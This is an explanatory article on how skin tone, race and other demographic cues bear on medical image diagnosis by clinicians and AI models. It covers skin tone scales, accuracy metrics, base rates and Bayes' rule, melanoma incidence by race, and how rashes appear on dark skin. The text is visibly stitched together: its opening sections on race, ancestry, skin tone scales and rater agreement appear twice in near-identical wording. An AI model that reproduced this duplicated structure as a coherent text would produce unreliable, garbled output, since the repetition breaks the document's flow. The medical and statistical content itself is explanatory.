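# Skin tone, race and other demographic cues in medical image diagnosis: what they tell, how clinicians and AI use them, and who is harmed

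## Skin tone, race and the measures of diagnostic accuracy

Doctors diagnose many diseases by looking at images, such as a photograph of a rash, a magnified view of a mole or a chest X-ray, and AI models now do some of this work. The image or its accompanying form usually also contains demographic cues, which are signs of the patient's skin tone, race, sex or age that can sway the diagnosis. Some cues are easy to see, such as the colour of the skin around a rash, but AI models can also predict a patient's recorded race from chest X-rays in which radiologists see no sign of it.

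Any such cue raises four questions: whether it carries information about the disease, whether a human or machine reader can detect it, whether changing it would change the diagnosis, and whether patients are worse off as a result. People often mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another. A model may encode race, in the sense that someone could predict race from its internal numbers, even though its diagnoses do not depend on race. A diagnosis may also depend heavily on the patient's age and be better as a result.

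### Race, ancestry and skin tone

Skin tone is the visible colour of a person's skin. Race is the social category on the patient's record, which the patient usually picked from a list. Genetic ancestry is the population origin of a person's gene variants, which geneticists estimate from DNA.

People recorded as the same race can differ in skin tone and ancestry. Skin colour within Africa ranges from the very dark skin of Nilo-Saharan herders to the much lighter skin of the San of southern Africa, as Bose, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *The genetic architecture of human skin pigmentation*. A hospital clerk in Boston would very likely record a person from either group as Black, even though southern African hunter-gatherers are also genetically quite distinct from other African populations.

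Race and ancestry match more closely within the United States, but still imperfectly. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, analysed the genomes of 230,016 volunteers in a large American health study. Participants who called themselves Black or African American had on average 83% African and 14% European ancestry, but 483 of them, about 1%, had at least half European ancestry. About 93% of the genetic variation lay within the racial and ethnic groups. Racial categories also differ between countries. Brazilians may give a different race in a different social setting, and the Netherlands classifies people by country of birth instead. So a difference in disease or error rates by recorded race does not by itself show an effect of genes or skin colour.

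### How researchers measure skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale, the most widely used scale, was designed to help set doses for a psoriasis treatment rather than to measure skin tone. Thomas Fitzpatrick, a Harvard dermatologist, proposed it in 1975, when patients were being given a drug that sensitises the skin to light, followed by ultraviolet A. EyeWiki's *The Fitzpatrick Scale* reports that patients with similar hair and eye colour often tolerated quite different doses. Fitzpatrick therefore sorted people by how they burn and tan, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns and always tans darkly. The original version covered only lighter skin, types I to IV, and types V and VI were added later.

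Those definitions don't include skin colour. A person's type is fixed for life, while their skin tone changes with sun exposure. Researchers nonetheless use Fitzpatrick type as a colour scale, often by having someone compare a photograph with a row of swatches, although no official swatches exist. *Unifying the spectrum* (Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues, 2026) compared a common version of the swatches with 15,256 measurements of light reflected from real skin. Types I to IV were about 10 units of lightness apart on a scale of 100, while types V and VI were about 30 apart, so the Fitzpatrick scale is coarsest for the darker skin it was extended to include.

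The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022 with Ellis Monk, a scholar of social perception and inequality, has ten shades and is meant for labelling images by skin colour. In *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness* (Schumann and Olanubi, 2023), five photographers in the United States placed the person in a picture between shades 5 and 7, while five in India placed the same person between 3 and 5. Trained annotators from five countries also differed by region, but their pooled answer was close to Monk's own label, which is reassuring if his labels are taken as the truth. Bernat and colleagues found that only three of the ten shades matched the skin in their archive well, but the archive has no cohort from sub-Saharan Africa, which may explain some of the poor fit at the dark end.

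The Individual Typology Angle, or ITA, replaces the human eye with arithmetic. A camera or a handheld colour meter records the skin's lightness L\* (0 is black, 100 is white) and its position b\* on an axis from blue to yellow, and then

$$\mathrm{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

Skin with L\* = 70 and b\* = 15 has an ITA of about 53 degrees, which is light. With L\* = 35 and the same b\* the angle is −45 degrees, which is dark. The formula leaves out the red–green axis completely, so two people whose skin differs only in redness get the same number. (Redness matters a good deal in dermatology, partly because inflammation is harder to see on dark skin.)

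### How well the scales agree

Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of skin tone scales in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*. They recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer centre, spread almost evenly over the six Fitzpatrick types, and measured each at many sites on the body. Two raters using the Monk scale in the same room reached a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A colour meter pressed to the skin three times gave nearly identical readings. Fitzpatrick type fitted the measured colours worst of the scales tested, and the ten patients of type IV included people recorded as White, Black, Asian and American Indian. The Monk scale fitted better, but its shades also overlapped heavily.

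Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, found much lower agreement. Three annotators labelled facial images of 90 hospital patients in San Francisco. Kappas between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.29 to 0.64 and hardly differed between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. The setting probably explains most of the contrast with New York, since these annotators worked from cropped images on unstandardised screens. They also rated patients closer to the middle of the scale than the patients rated themselves. I would not make too much of this difference, because the patients rated themselves without a mirror, and random error in their ratings would produce some of it.

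## Skin tone, race and the measures of diagnostic accuracy

Doctors diagnose many diseases from images, such as a photograph of a rash, a magnified view of a mole or a chest X-ray, and AI models now do some of the same work. The image, or the form that comes with it, usually also contains a demographic cue, meaning a sign of the patient's skin tone, race, sex or age that can sway the diagnosis. Anyone can see the colour of the skin around a rash, but AI models can also predict a patient's recorded race from chest X-rays in which radiologists see no sign of it.

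For a cue such as skin tone or race, we can ask whether it carries information about the disease, whether a clinician or model can detect it, whether the diagnosis depends on it (would change if the cue changed), and whether that dependence harms patients. People often treat the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another. For example, a model may encode race, meaning that race can be predicted from its internal activations, even though its diagnoses do not depend on race. A diagnosis may also depend heavily on the patient's age and be better as a result.

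### Race, ancestry and skin tone

Skin tone is the visible colour of a person's skin. Race is the social category on the patient's record, which the patient usually picked from a list. Genetic ancestry is the population origin of a person's gene variants, which geneticists estimate from DNA.

Two people can easily share a race but differ in skin tone and ancestry. *The genetic architecture of human skin pigmentation* (Bose, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how skin colour within Africa ranges from the very dark skin of Nilo-Saharan herders to the lighter skin of the San of southern Africa. A hospital clerk in Boston would very likely record people from both groups as Black. The two groups also differ in ancestry, since southern African hunter-gatherers such as the San are genetically distinct from other African populations.

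Within the United States, race and ancestry match more closely, though far from perfectly. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, analysed the genomes of 230,016 volunteers in a large American health study. Participants who called themselves Black or African American had on average 83% African and 14% European ancestry, but 483 of them, about 1%, had at least half European ancestry. About 93% of the genetic variation lay within the racial and ethnic groups. Other countries also use racial categories differently. Brazilians may give a different race in a different social setting, and the Netherlands classifies people by country of birth instead. So a study that finds a disease or an error rate differs by recorded race has not yet shown an effect of genes or skin colour.

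### How researchers measure skin tone

The most widely used skin tone scale was designed to help set treatment doses, not to measure skin tone. Thomas Fitzpatrick, a Harvard dermatologist, proposed it in 1975 for psoriasis patients who were given a drug that sensitises the skin to light, followed by ultraviolet A. EyeWiki's *The Fitzpatrick Scale* recounts that patients with similar hair and eye colour often tolerated quite different doses. Fitzpatrick therefore sorted people by how they burn and tan, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns and always tans darkly. The original version covered only lighter skin, with types I to IV, and types V and VI were added later.

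Those definitions don't include skin colour. A person's type stays the same for life, but their skin tone changes with sun exposure. Researchers still use Fitzpatrick type as a colour scale, often by having someone compare a photograph with a row of swatches, though no official swatches exist. *Unifying the spectrum* (Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues, 2026) compared a common version of the swatches with an archive of 15,256 measurements of light reflected from real skin. Types I to IV were about 10 units of lightness apart on a scale of 100, while types V and VI were about 30 apart, so the swatches are coarsest for dark skin.

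The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022 with Ellis Monk, an academic who studies social perception and inequality, has ten shades for labelling people by skin colour. In *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness*, Schumann and Olanubi (2023) had photographers label the same picture. Five in the United States placed the person between shades 5 and 7, and five in India between 3 and 5. Trained annotators from five countries also differed by region, although their pooled label was close to Monk's own, which is reassuring only if Monk's label is correct. Bernat and colleagues found that only three of the ten shades matched the skin in their archive well, but the archive has no cohort from sub-Saharan Africa, which may explain some of the poor fit at the dark end.

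The Individual Typology Angle, or ITA, replaces the human eye with arithmetic. A camera or a handheld colour meter records the skin's lightness L\* (0 is black, 100 is white) and its position b\* on an axis from blue to yellow, and then

$$\mathrm{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

Skin with L\* = 70 and b\* = 15 has an ITA of about 53 degrees, which is light. With L\* = 35 and the same b\* the angle is −45 degrees, which is dark. The formula leaves out the red–green axis completely, so two people whose skin differs only in redness get the same number. (Redness matters a good deal in dermatology, partly because inflammation is harder to see on dark skin.)

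### How well the scales agree

Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of skin tone scales in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*. They recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer centre, spread almost evenly over the six Fitzpatrick types, and assessed each at many sites on the body. Two raters using the Monk scale in person reached a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A colour meter pressed to the same spot three times gave nearly identical readings. Of the scales they tried, Fitzpatrick type matched the measured colours worst. The Monk scale matched them better, but its shades also overlapped heavily. The ten patients of Fitzpatrick type IV included people recorded as White, Black, Asian and American Indian.

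Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) found much lower agreement in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*. Three annotators labelled facial images of 90 hospital patients in San Francisco, and kappas between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.29 to 0.64, with hardly any difference between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. The setting probably explains much of the contrast with New York, since these annotators worked from cropped images on unstandardised screens. The annotators also rated patients closer to the middle of the scale than the patients rated themselves, but random error in the patients' own ratings, made without a mirror, would by itself produce some of that difference.

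Skin tone measurements also vary between instruments. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device's readings were almost perfectly repeatable, and the two ranked people in much the same order, but one gave skin tone angles about 36 degrees lower on average. One participant who reported type I skin had a reading of −32 degrees, in the range usually assigned to type VI.

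ITA is least reliable when computed from ordinary medical images. Weir and colleagues compared it with their colour meter and found almost no agreement (an intraclass correlation of 0.00 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect). Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026), in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, used it to predict the Fitzpatrick types that dermatologists had assigned. It was right 22.9% of the time, while always guessing the most common type would have been right 51.3% of the time. Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, got better results with Monk shades, matching 89 to 92% of clinical images taken under standard conditions, against 0 to 20% for Fitzpatrick types. However, most of their patients had medium skin tones, and the Monk figure drops to about two thirds when every shade counts equally.

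This is a serious practical problem because most public image collections have no skin tone labels. Researchers cannot call the patients back, so they have to label skin tone from the existing images.

### Measuring accuracy on 100 patients

Suppose a model scores 100 patients for some disease, and a reliable test later shows who had it. The numbers here are invented.

| Model's score | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
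|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| 25% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The base rate, the share of patients who have the disease, is 20%. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. With the threshold at 50%, the model flags the 20 patients in the 60% row. It catches 12 of the 20 sick patients, a sensitivity of 60%, and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 healthy ones, a false positive rate of 10%. The other 8 sick patients get a negative result, which is underdiagnosis. Lowering the threshold to 20%, without changing the model, raises sensitivity to 85% (17 of 20) and the false positive rate to 29% (23 of 80).

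AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, measures how well a model's scores separate sick patients from healthy ones, without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 1,600 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The pairs in which the sick patient scores higher, plus half the ties, total 1,320, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

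A model is calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the disease. The scores here do, since 5 of the 20 patients with a score of 25% had the disease, and the other rows match as well. If the model had given the same three rows scores of 20%, 50% and 90%, the order of the patients and the AUROC would not change, but a patient with a score of 90% would have only a 60% chance of having the disease.

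The share of flagged patients who are sick depends on the base rate of the disease. In the table, 12 of the 20 flagged patients are sick. Among 1,000 people of whom 20 have the disease, the same model, with the same 60% sensitivity and 10% false positive rate, flags 12 sick people and 98 healthy ones, so only about one flag in nine is correct. A single threshold can also produce different error rates in two groups because their scores are distributed differently.

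### How the models learn, and from what

An image classifier is a neural network, a series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on images with known diagnoses. The network outputs a score for each image, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error between the score and the correct answer. After many passes through the training set, developers test the network on images not used in training. Training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the diagnosis, whether or not it is a sign of disease. A model that relies on a feature only correlated with the disease in its training data has learned a shortcut, and may fail at another hospital.

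Medical image datasets are small by machine-learning standards, so developers rarely train a model from scratch. They usually start with a pretrained image encoder, a network that has already learned from a much larger set of images (often everyday photographs) to turn an image into a list of numbers summarising its content. They then either train a small classifier on those numbers or fine-tune the encoder, which means adjusting the whole network slightly.

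A vision-language chatbot joins an image encoder to a language model, which writes its reply word by word. It has no fixed list of diagnoses. The user can type the patient's race or age next to the picture, so the chatbot can get demographic cues from the text as well as the image. It does not naturally produce a score, so researchers who want an AUROC have to ask it for a percentage or find another workaround.

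A few public collections supply most of the evidence:

- MIMIC-CXR holds about 377,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital.
- CheXpert holds about 224,000 chest X-rays from Stanford.
- The ISIC Archive, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, gathers skin lesion images from many clinics, mostly dermoscopy (close-ups through a magnifying lens held to the skin).
- Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 ordinary clinical photographs of skin disease, labelled by Fitzpatrick type.
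- Diverse Dermatology Images has only 656 photographs, grouped as types I–II, III–IV and V–VI.

### What coarse groups do to measured bias

Studies often pair skin types, as Diverse Dermatology Images does, because there are seldom enough dark-skinned patients to fill six groups, but the grouping affects the results. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four networks on each of two dermoscopy collections to tell benign from malignant lesions, then measured the gaps between skin tone groups derived from image colour. With three groups, sensitivity differed by 20.9 percentage points on average and the false positive rate by 13.6. With six groups, the gaps were 28.6 and 21.8 points.

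Some of that increase is arithmetic. The rate for a merged group is an average of its parts, so splitting the group can widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates but never narrow it. Chance also tends to widen the gap when groups are small, because a few misclassified lesions can change their rates substantially. The three-group figure therefore probably hides some real differences, and the six-group figure probably exaggerates them.

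How skin types are grouped also matters in training. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 165 images of types I–II and tested it on other patients of those types, where it reached an AUROC of 0.87. A network trained on the same number of images from types I–IV reached 0.84. The loss is small. It held on average over 20 runs, but those runs reshuffled the same modest pool of photographs.

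One response is to stop grouping people by skin tone. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* that any category hides people whose skin tone is unusual within it. They measure how far the colours in each image are from those of a typical image in the collection, and give rare tones more weight in training. The argument is sound, but the colours are ITA values taken from dermoscopy images, and such values barely agreed with the colour meter in New York. Comparing images with one another is safer than relying on absolute ITA values, but only if the images were all taken with the same cameras and lighting, which is often not the case in collections pooled from several clinics.

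## When a demographic attribute carries diagnostic information

A patient's race, skin tone, sex or age can help with a diagnosis in three ways. It may shift the base rate, as with melanoma, which is far more common in light-skinned people than in dark-skinned people. It may change how the disease looks, as when a rash that is bright red on pale skin looks violet or brown on dark skin. Or it may be linked to the disease only because of how people collected the data, for example if most of the sick patients came from a hospital that treats older people. Differences in base rate and appearance often hold across clinics, but a link that comes from data collection usually doesn't, so relying on it is a shortcut.

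### How the links arise

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) drew these links as causal diagrams in *No Fair Lunch*. A disease produces visible signs in an image, and someone records a label, such as a biopsy result. Models have to learn from the label because nobody observes the disease directly. An attribute like race can affect the disease (one group gets it more often), the signs (the disease looks different in one group) or the label (doctors apply different criteria to different groups).

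A link between a demographic attribute and a disease can have a biological cause or an administrative one. Age predicts Alzheimer's disease on brain scans because older people get it more often. Race may predict biopsy results because some groups struggle to get a dermatology appointment, which skews the sample of patients in the dataset. Differences in how a disease looks can also have either kind of cause. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, while a disease may look more advanced on one town's ultrasound scans because doctors there refer patients later. Several causes can also act together. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset that has more sick men than sick women because of some mixture of physiology, demographics and past inequalities in care.

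Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether a demographic link would still exist in a clinic without unequal treatment. Age would still be linked to Alzheimer's there, but race would no longer be linked to access to a dermatologist. The test is sensible, but applying it requires already knowing why the link exists, and a collection of images and labels doesn't contain that information.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, deliberately strengthened the link between age and fluid around the lungs in a collection of chest X-rays. Patients with fluid were on average 51.3 years old, and those without it 48.2. The researchers preferentially removed older patients without fluid and younger patients with it until the gap was 11.2 years, which made age a better predictor of fluid in the altered collection. Models trained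 on that collection reached an average AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.882 before the change.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of a base rate on a diagnosis. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{finding}\mid\text{disease})}{P(\text{finding}\mid\text{no disease})}$$

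The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose some feature of a mole appears in 60% of melanomas and 3% of harmless moles, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose also that two patients have illustrative base rates of 3% and 0.15%. Finding the feature raises the first patient's odds of melanoma from 0.031 to 0.62, a probability of about 38%. It raises the second patient's odds from 0.0015 to 0.030, a probability of about 3%, which is roughly the first patient's risk before anyone looked at the mole.

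A likelihood ratio of 20 is also generous. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 85.7% for melanoma and a false positive rate of 18.7%. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, so a positive result would raise the probability of melanoma from a base rate of 3% to 12%, or from 0.15% to 0.7%.

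The calculation assumes that the feature is equally informative on every skin tone. Pham and colleagues found that dermoscopy studies rarely report accuracy by skin tone and that most studies of darker skin are small, so there is little evidence for or against this assumption.

### Melanoma incidence by race

The American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Melanoma Skin Cancer* puts the lifetime risk of melanoma in the United States at about 3% for White people, 0.5% for Hispanic people and 0.1% for Black people. Yearly rates for White and Black people differ by a similar factor, at 30.6 and 0.9 new cases per 100,000 for 2016 to 2020, according to *Precision Oncology in Melanoma*. The most recent rate for the whole population, in *Statistics at a Glance* from the national cancer registry programme (SEER), is 22.3 per 100,000 a year for 2019 to 2023.

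The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of melanoma and on where people live. Hoyt, Callister and colleagues (2026), in *Melanoma disparities in Utah*, compared Utah, which has strong sun and an outdoor culture, with 16 other registries between 2000 and 2021. Their rates are new cases per 100,000 people a year:

| Type of melanoma and place | White | Hispanic | Other non-White |
|---|---|---|---|
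| Superficial spreading, other registries | 8.89 | 1.11 | 0.24 |
| Superficial spreading, Utah | 15.37 | 2.81 | 1.16 |
| Nodular, other registries | 1.99 | 0.48 | not given |
| Acral lentiginous (palms, soles, nails), other registries | 0.20 | 0.27 | not given |

Outside Utah, superficial spreading melanoma was 36 times as common in White people as in non-White, non-Hispanic people. In Utah, it was 13 times as common. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and population disparities in cutaneous melanoma in the United States*, also found that the gap between White people and other groups is wider among the young than among the old.

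Reported melanoma rates for American Indian and Alaska Native people can depend heavily on how a person's race is recorded. *Disparities in Cutaneous Melanoma Diagnosis and Survival* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects studies with yearly rates for this group from 1.6 per 100,000, in registry data for 1992 to 2002, to 16.4 in Oklahoma, where the White rate was 27.4. Some of that range reflects real differences between places and periods, but registries also sometimes record Native patients under another race, which lowers the reported Native rate.

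Most of the link between race and melanoma among Black and White Americans is a true difference in base rates, although diagnosis rates may exaggerate it. Doctors may miss melanomas in Black patients, and they may overdiagnose White patients by finding early melanomas that would never have done harm. Deaths allow a rough check. *Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival* reports a five-year relative survival of 93.2% for White patients and 67.6% for Black patients. Multiplying new cases by the share of patients who don't survive gives about 2.1 deaths per 100,000 White people and 0.3 per 100,000 Black people, a sevenfold gap compared with a 34-fold gap in diagnoses. The real difference in disease is probably larger than sevenfold, because Black patients more often learn of their melanoma after it has spread, which adds to their deaths, but it may well be smaller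 than 34-fold.

### The base rate among referred lesions

Incidence counts the people who develop melanoma in a year, and lifetime risk counts those who ever will. Neither is the probability that a mole a dermatologist is examining is a melanoma. Dermatologists see lesions that have already worried somebody. In one randomised trial that Pham and colleagues describe, 18.9% of the lesions that doctors found suspect after the usual examination were malignant. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise that probability to about 82%.

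Referral acts as a diagnostic test before the dermatologist's own. The odds of malignancy among referred lesions equal the odds among all lesions multiplied by a ratio, the chance that a malignant lesion is referred divided by the chance that a benign one is. If family doctors refer light-skinned and dark-skinned patients by the same standard and with the same accuracy, both groups' odds rise by the same factor, and a 20-fold gap in odds stays 20-fold. For the gap to vanish, the ratio would have to be about 20 times as high for dark-skinned patients.

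Referral is probably somewhat more selective for dark-skinned patients. Light-skinned people tend to have more moles and sun damage, so they bring in more harmless lesions, and a doctor who thinks of melanoma as a disease of pale skin may refer a dark-skinned patient only when the lesion looks alarming. The gap in melanoma rates between light- and dark-skinned patients is then narrower in a clinic than in the population, but how much narrower has to be estimated from that clinic's own records.

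Public image collections are a poor guide to how skin cancer risk varies with skin tone. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, give the counts for Diverse Dermatology Images, in which a biopsy confirmed every diagnosis. The malignant share is 24% (49 of 208 lesions) on types I–II, the lightest skin, 31% on types III–IV, and 23% (48 of 207) on types V–VI, the darkest. Someone who mistook the collection for a sample of the public would wrongly conclude that skin tone is unrelated to skin cancer.

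The curators produced that near-equality by choosing lesions on types I–II to match those on types V–VI, including by kind of diagnosis, so that they could compare accuracy on light and dark skin. Both groups have 159 benign lesions. The matching suits that purpose, but it means the dataset can't be used to estimate how often a biopsied lesion on dark skin turns out malignant at Stanford, let alone elsewhere. "Malignant" here also covers basal cell carcinoma, lymphoma and other cancers, whose rates vary with skin tone in different ways.

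A model that learned its probabilities from such a collection would need correcting before use. Suppose it gives a 50% score to one lesion on light skin and one on dark skin. If the base rates are 3% and 0.15% respectively, Bayes' rule reduces those scores to about 9% and 0.5%. The corrected figures still assume that harmless lesions in the new clinic look like those in the collection, which all looked suspicious enough to biopsy.

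### Keloids and sarcoidosis

A keloid is a scar that keeps growing beyond the edges of the original wound. Brown and colleagues list both keloids and melanoma as conditions whose frequency varies with skin tone, and keloids are more common in darker skin. Pigment itself is unlikely to be the cause, because people with albinism in Tanzania, whose skin has very little pigment, get keloids about as often as their dark-skinned neighbours. Dark skin seems to be a marker for ancestry here, and a model that estimated keloid risk from skin colour would underestimate it in people with albinism.

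Sarcoidosis is a disease in which clumps of immune cells form in the lungs and other organs. On a chest X-ray it often appears as enlarged lymph nodes on both sides, which can also be a sign of lymphoma or tuberculosis. Black Americans get sarcoidosis roughly two to three times as often as White Americans, so in an American hospital, a patient's race shifts the odds between these diagnoses.

The shift doesn't transfer well to other countries. Scandinavians have some of the highest recorded rates of sarcoidosis, while recorded rates are low in much of Africa. Some of the African figures probably reflect missed cases, because tuberculosis is common there, looks similar and is the diagnosis doctors expect. American figures may err in the opposite direction if doctors, having learned that sarcoidosis is typical of Black patients, test them for it more often. The link between race and sarcoidosis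 therefore mixes a real difference in base rate with a difference in who gets tested, and no one can cleanly separate the two using only images and labels.

### Inflammation on dark skin

Inflamed skin turns red because small blood vessels near the surface widen and fill. On dark skin, melanin above those vessels absorbs much of the light on its way in and out, so the redness is fainter and mixes with brown. *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility* (Forsyth, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025) reviews how this changes the appearance of skin diseases. Atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, is bright red on light skin and violet, grey or brown on dark skin. Psoriasis on dark skin forms violet-brown plaques, and the scale may stand out more than the colour. In rosacea on dark skin, pigment masks the redness, so a doctor may have to look for flushing, visible vessels or swelling.

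In this case, the attribute changes the likelihood ratio and can leave the base rate unchanged. As an invented example, suppose bright redness appears in 90% of eczema cases on light skin, in 30% on dark skin, and in 10% of patients of either skin tone who have something else. The absence of redness then divides the odds of eczema by nine on light skin but reduces them by only about a fifth on dark skin. A doctor who ruled out eczema on dark skin because there was no redness would often be wrong, and clinicians do make more errors on dark skin.

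The location of eczema can mislead doctors, as can its colour. Forsyth and colleagues write that eczema in Black and Hispanic patients more often affects the outer surfaces of the limbs, while doctors learn to look for it in the creases of the elbows and knees. They also cite a finding that Black children are nearly six times as likely to present with severe disease, though that figure comes from one study.

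Severity scores may then understate how ill these patients are. The Eczema Area and Severity Index grades redness, thickness, scratch marks and skin thickening from 0 to 3 each, then weights the total by the area affected. A patient with true grades of 3, 2, 2 and 2 has a total of 9. If the doctor sees only slight redness and grades it 1, the total falls to 7, which could keep the patient out of a drug trial that requires severe disease.

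Some evidence goes against this worry. In a 2017 study that Forsyth and colleagues describe, doctors scoring patients with darker skin agreed with one another nearly as well as they did for lighter skin, and disagreed about redness no more than about the other signs. But doctors can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all miss the redness.

Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, usually begins with a spreading red patch, sometimes with a ring. Doctors can diagnose it from this rash alone, before blood tests turn positive, but on dark skin the patch can look like a bruise or go unnoticed. In the United States, Black patients are more likely than White patients to be diagnosed only after later signs such as arthritis appear. Missed rashes also lower the recorded rate of Lyme disease among Black people, making it look rarer in this group than it is. A model trained on those records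 would learn to underestimate the probability of Lyme disease in the patients whose rash is hardest to see.

### Palms, soles and nails

Doctors often learn that melanoma in dark-skinned people appears on the palms, soles or under the nails. The incidence of this acral type is similar across groups, between 1.5 and 2.8 cases per million people a year, but it makes up a larger share of melanomas in Black patients because other melanomas are so rare in Black people. *Clinical Characteristics and Special Considerations in the Management of Rare Melanoma Subtypes* gives the share as 33–36% in Black patients and 1% in White patients. Overall melanoma incidence is 0.9 cases per 100,000 in Black people and 30.6 in White people, so acral melanoma comes to roughly 0.3 cases per 100,000 in both groups.

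Other estimates of the share are lower. The highest figure for any group in *Acral lentiginous melanoma incidence by sex, race, ethnicity, and stage* is 19.1%. Some of the disagreement may arise because registries leave the type unspecified for many melanomas in Black patients, and the share depends on whether the total includes those cases.

Race greatly changes the odds that a mole on the back is melanoma, but changes them very little for a spot on the sole of the foot. A model that applied the same race adjustment to every lesion would underestimate the risk from acral lesions (those on the palms, soles or nails) in Black patients, for whom they account for a large part of the melanoma risk.

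Melanoma also has different signs on the palms and soles, where doctors check whether pigment follows the ridges of the skin, which suggests melanoma, or the furrows, which usually doesn't. Pham and colleagues describe a test of one checklist for these sites, in which 175 readers assessed 533 moles and 144 melanomas. With the checklist, sensitivity was 92.5% and the false positive rate was 35%, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of only 2.6. The readers did no better with the checklist than by recognising patterns without it.

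Healthy tissue can also vary with skin tone. A dark band along the nail can be a melanoma, but harmless bands are common in dark-skinned people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a band appears in 90% of nail melanomas whatever the patient's skin tone, in 1% of healthy light-skinned people and in 50% of healthy dark-skinned people. Its likelihood ratio is then 90 for a light-skinned patient and 1.8 for a dark-skinned one. In practice a doctor would look for a band that is widening, uneven in colour or spreading onto the surrounding skin, because those signs are more informative than the band itself.

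### What an attribute adds once the image is seen

Everything so far concerns how an attribute relates to disease without the image, but a doctor or model that has the image needs a different probability. Let Y be the disease, X the image and A the attribute. P(Y|A) is the probability of disease given only the attribute, such as the melanoma rate for a patient's race. P(Y|X) is the probability given only the image, and P(Y|X,A) is the probability given both. The attribute adds information to the image only if P(Y|X,A) differs from P(Y|X).

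Suppose the melanoma feature from the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 20, appears in a photograph cropped so tightly around the mole that the patient's skin tone doesn't show. Half the population is light-skinned, with a 3% base rate of melanoma, and half is dark-skinned, with a 0.15% base rate. Among 200,000 people, 100,000 from each half, 1,890 with melanoma and about 5,900 without it have the feature, so the best estimate of the chance of melanoma from the photograph alone is 24%. Someone who also knows the skin tone can correct this to 38% for a light-skinned patient or 3% for a dark-skinned one.

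If the photograph includes the surrounding skin, an ideal reader sees that the skin is light and arrives at 38% without help. A note saying "light skin" does not change the estimate, because the image already shows this. In general, if A can be read exactly from X, A adds no information to X, and P(Y|X,A) = P(Y|X). The reader still uses skin tone, but gets it from the picture, so an experiment in which typing in the skin tone fails to improve accuracy does not show that skin tone is uninformative.

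Real readers fall short of that ideal. A model's training data may include too few dark-skinned patients for it to learn how their base rate or their rashes differ, and race is only partly visible in skin colour. Jones and colleagues argue that developers may likewise need to supply a patient's age alongside a brain scan if the model can't estimate it well from the image. Whether race should inform a diagnosis in this way is a separate question.

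An attribute can also add nothing because the image settles the diagnosis. A scar that has grown well past its wound is almost certainly a keloid. If that finding had a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability of a keloid would be 91% in a group with a 1% base rate and 99% in a group with a 10% base rate, and treatment would be the same. Ancestry and family history matter more before there is any scar, when a surgeon is deciding whether to cut out a harmless mole.

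Conversely, an attribute that doesn't predict disease by itself can become informative once there is an image to interpret, as in glaucoma. Nerve fibres leave the back of the eye for the brain at the optic disc, which has a pale hollow in its middle called the cup. Glaucoma kills nerve fibres, so the cup grows. But a healthy large disc also has a large cup, because a similar number of fibres pass through a wider opening, and people of African descent have larger discs on average than people of European descent.

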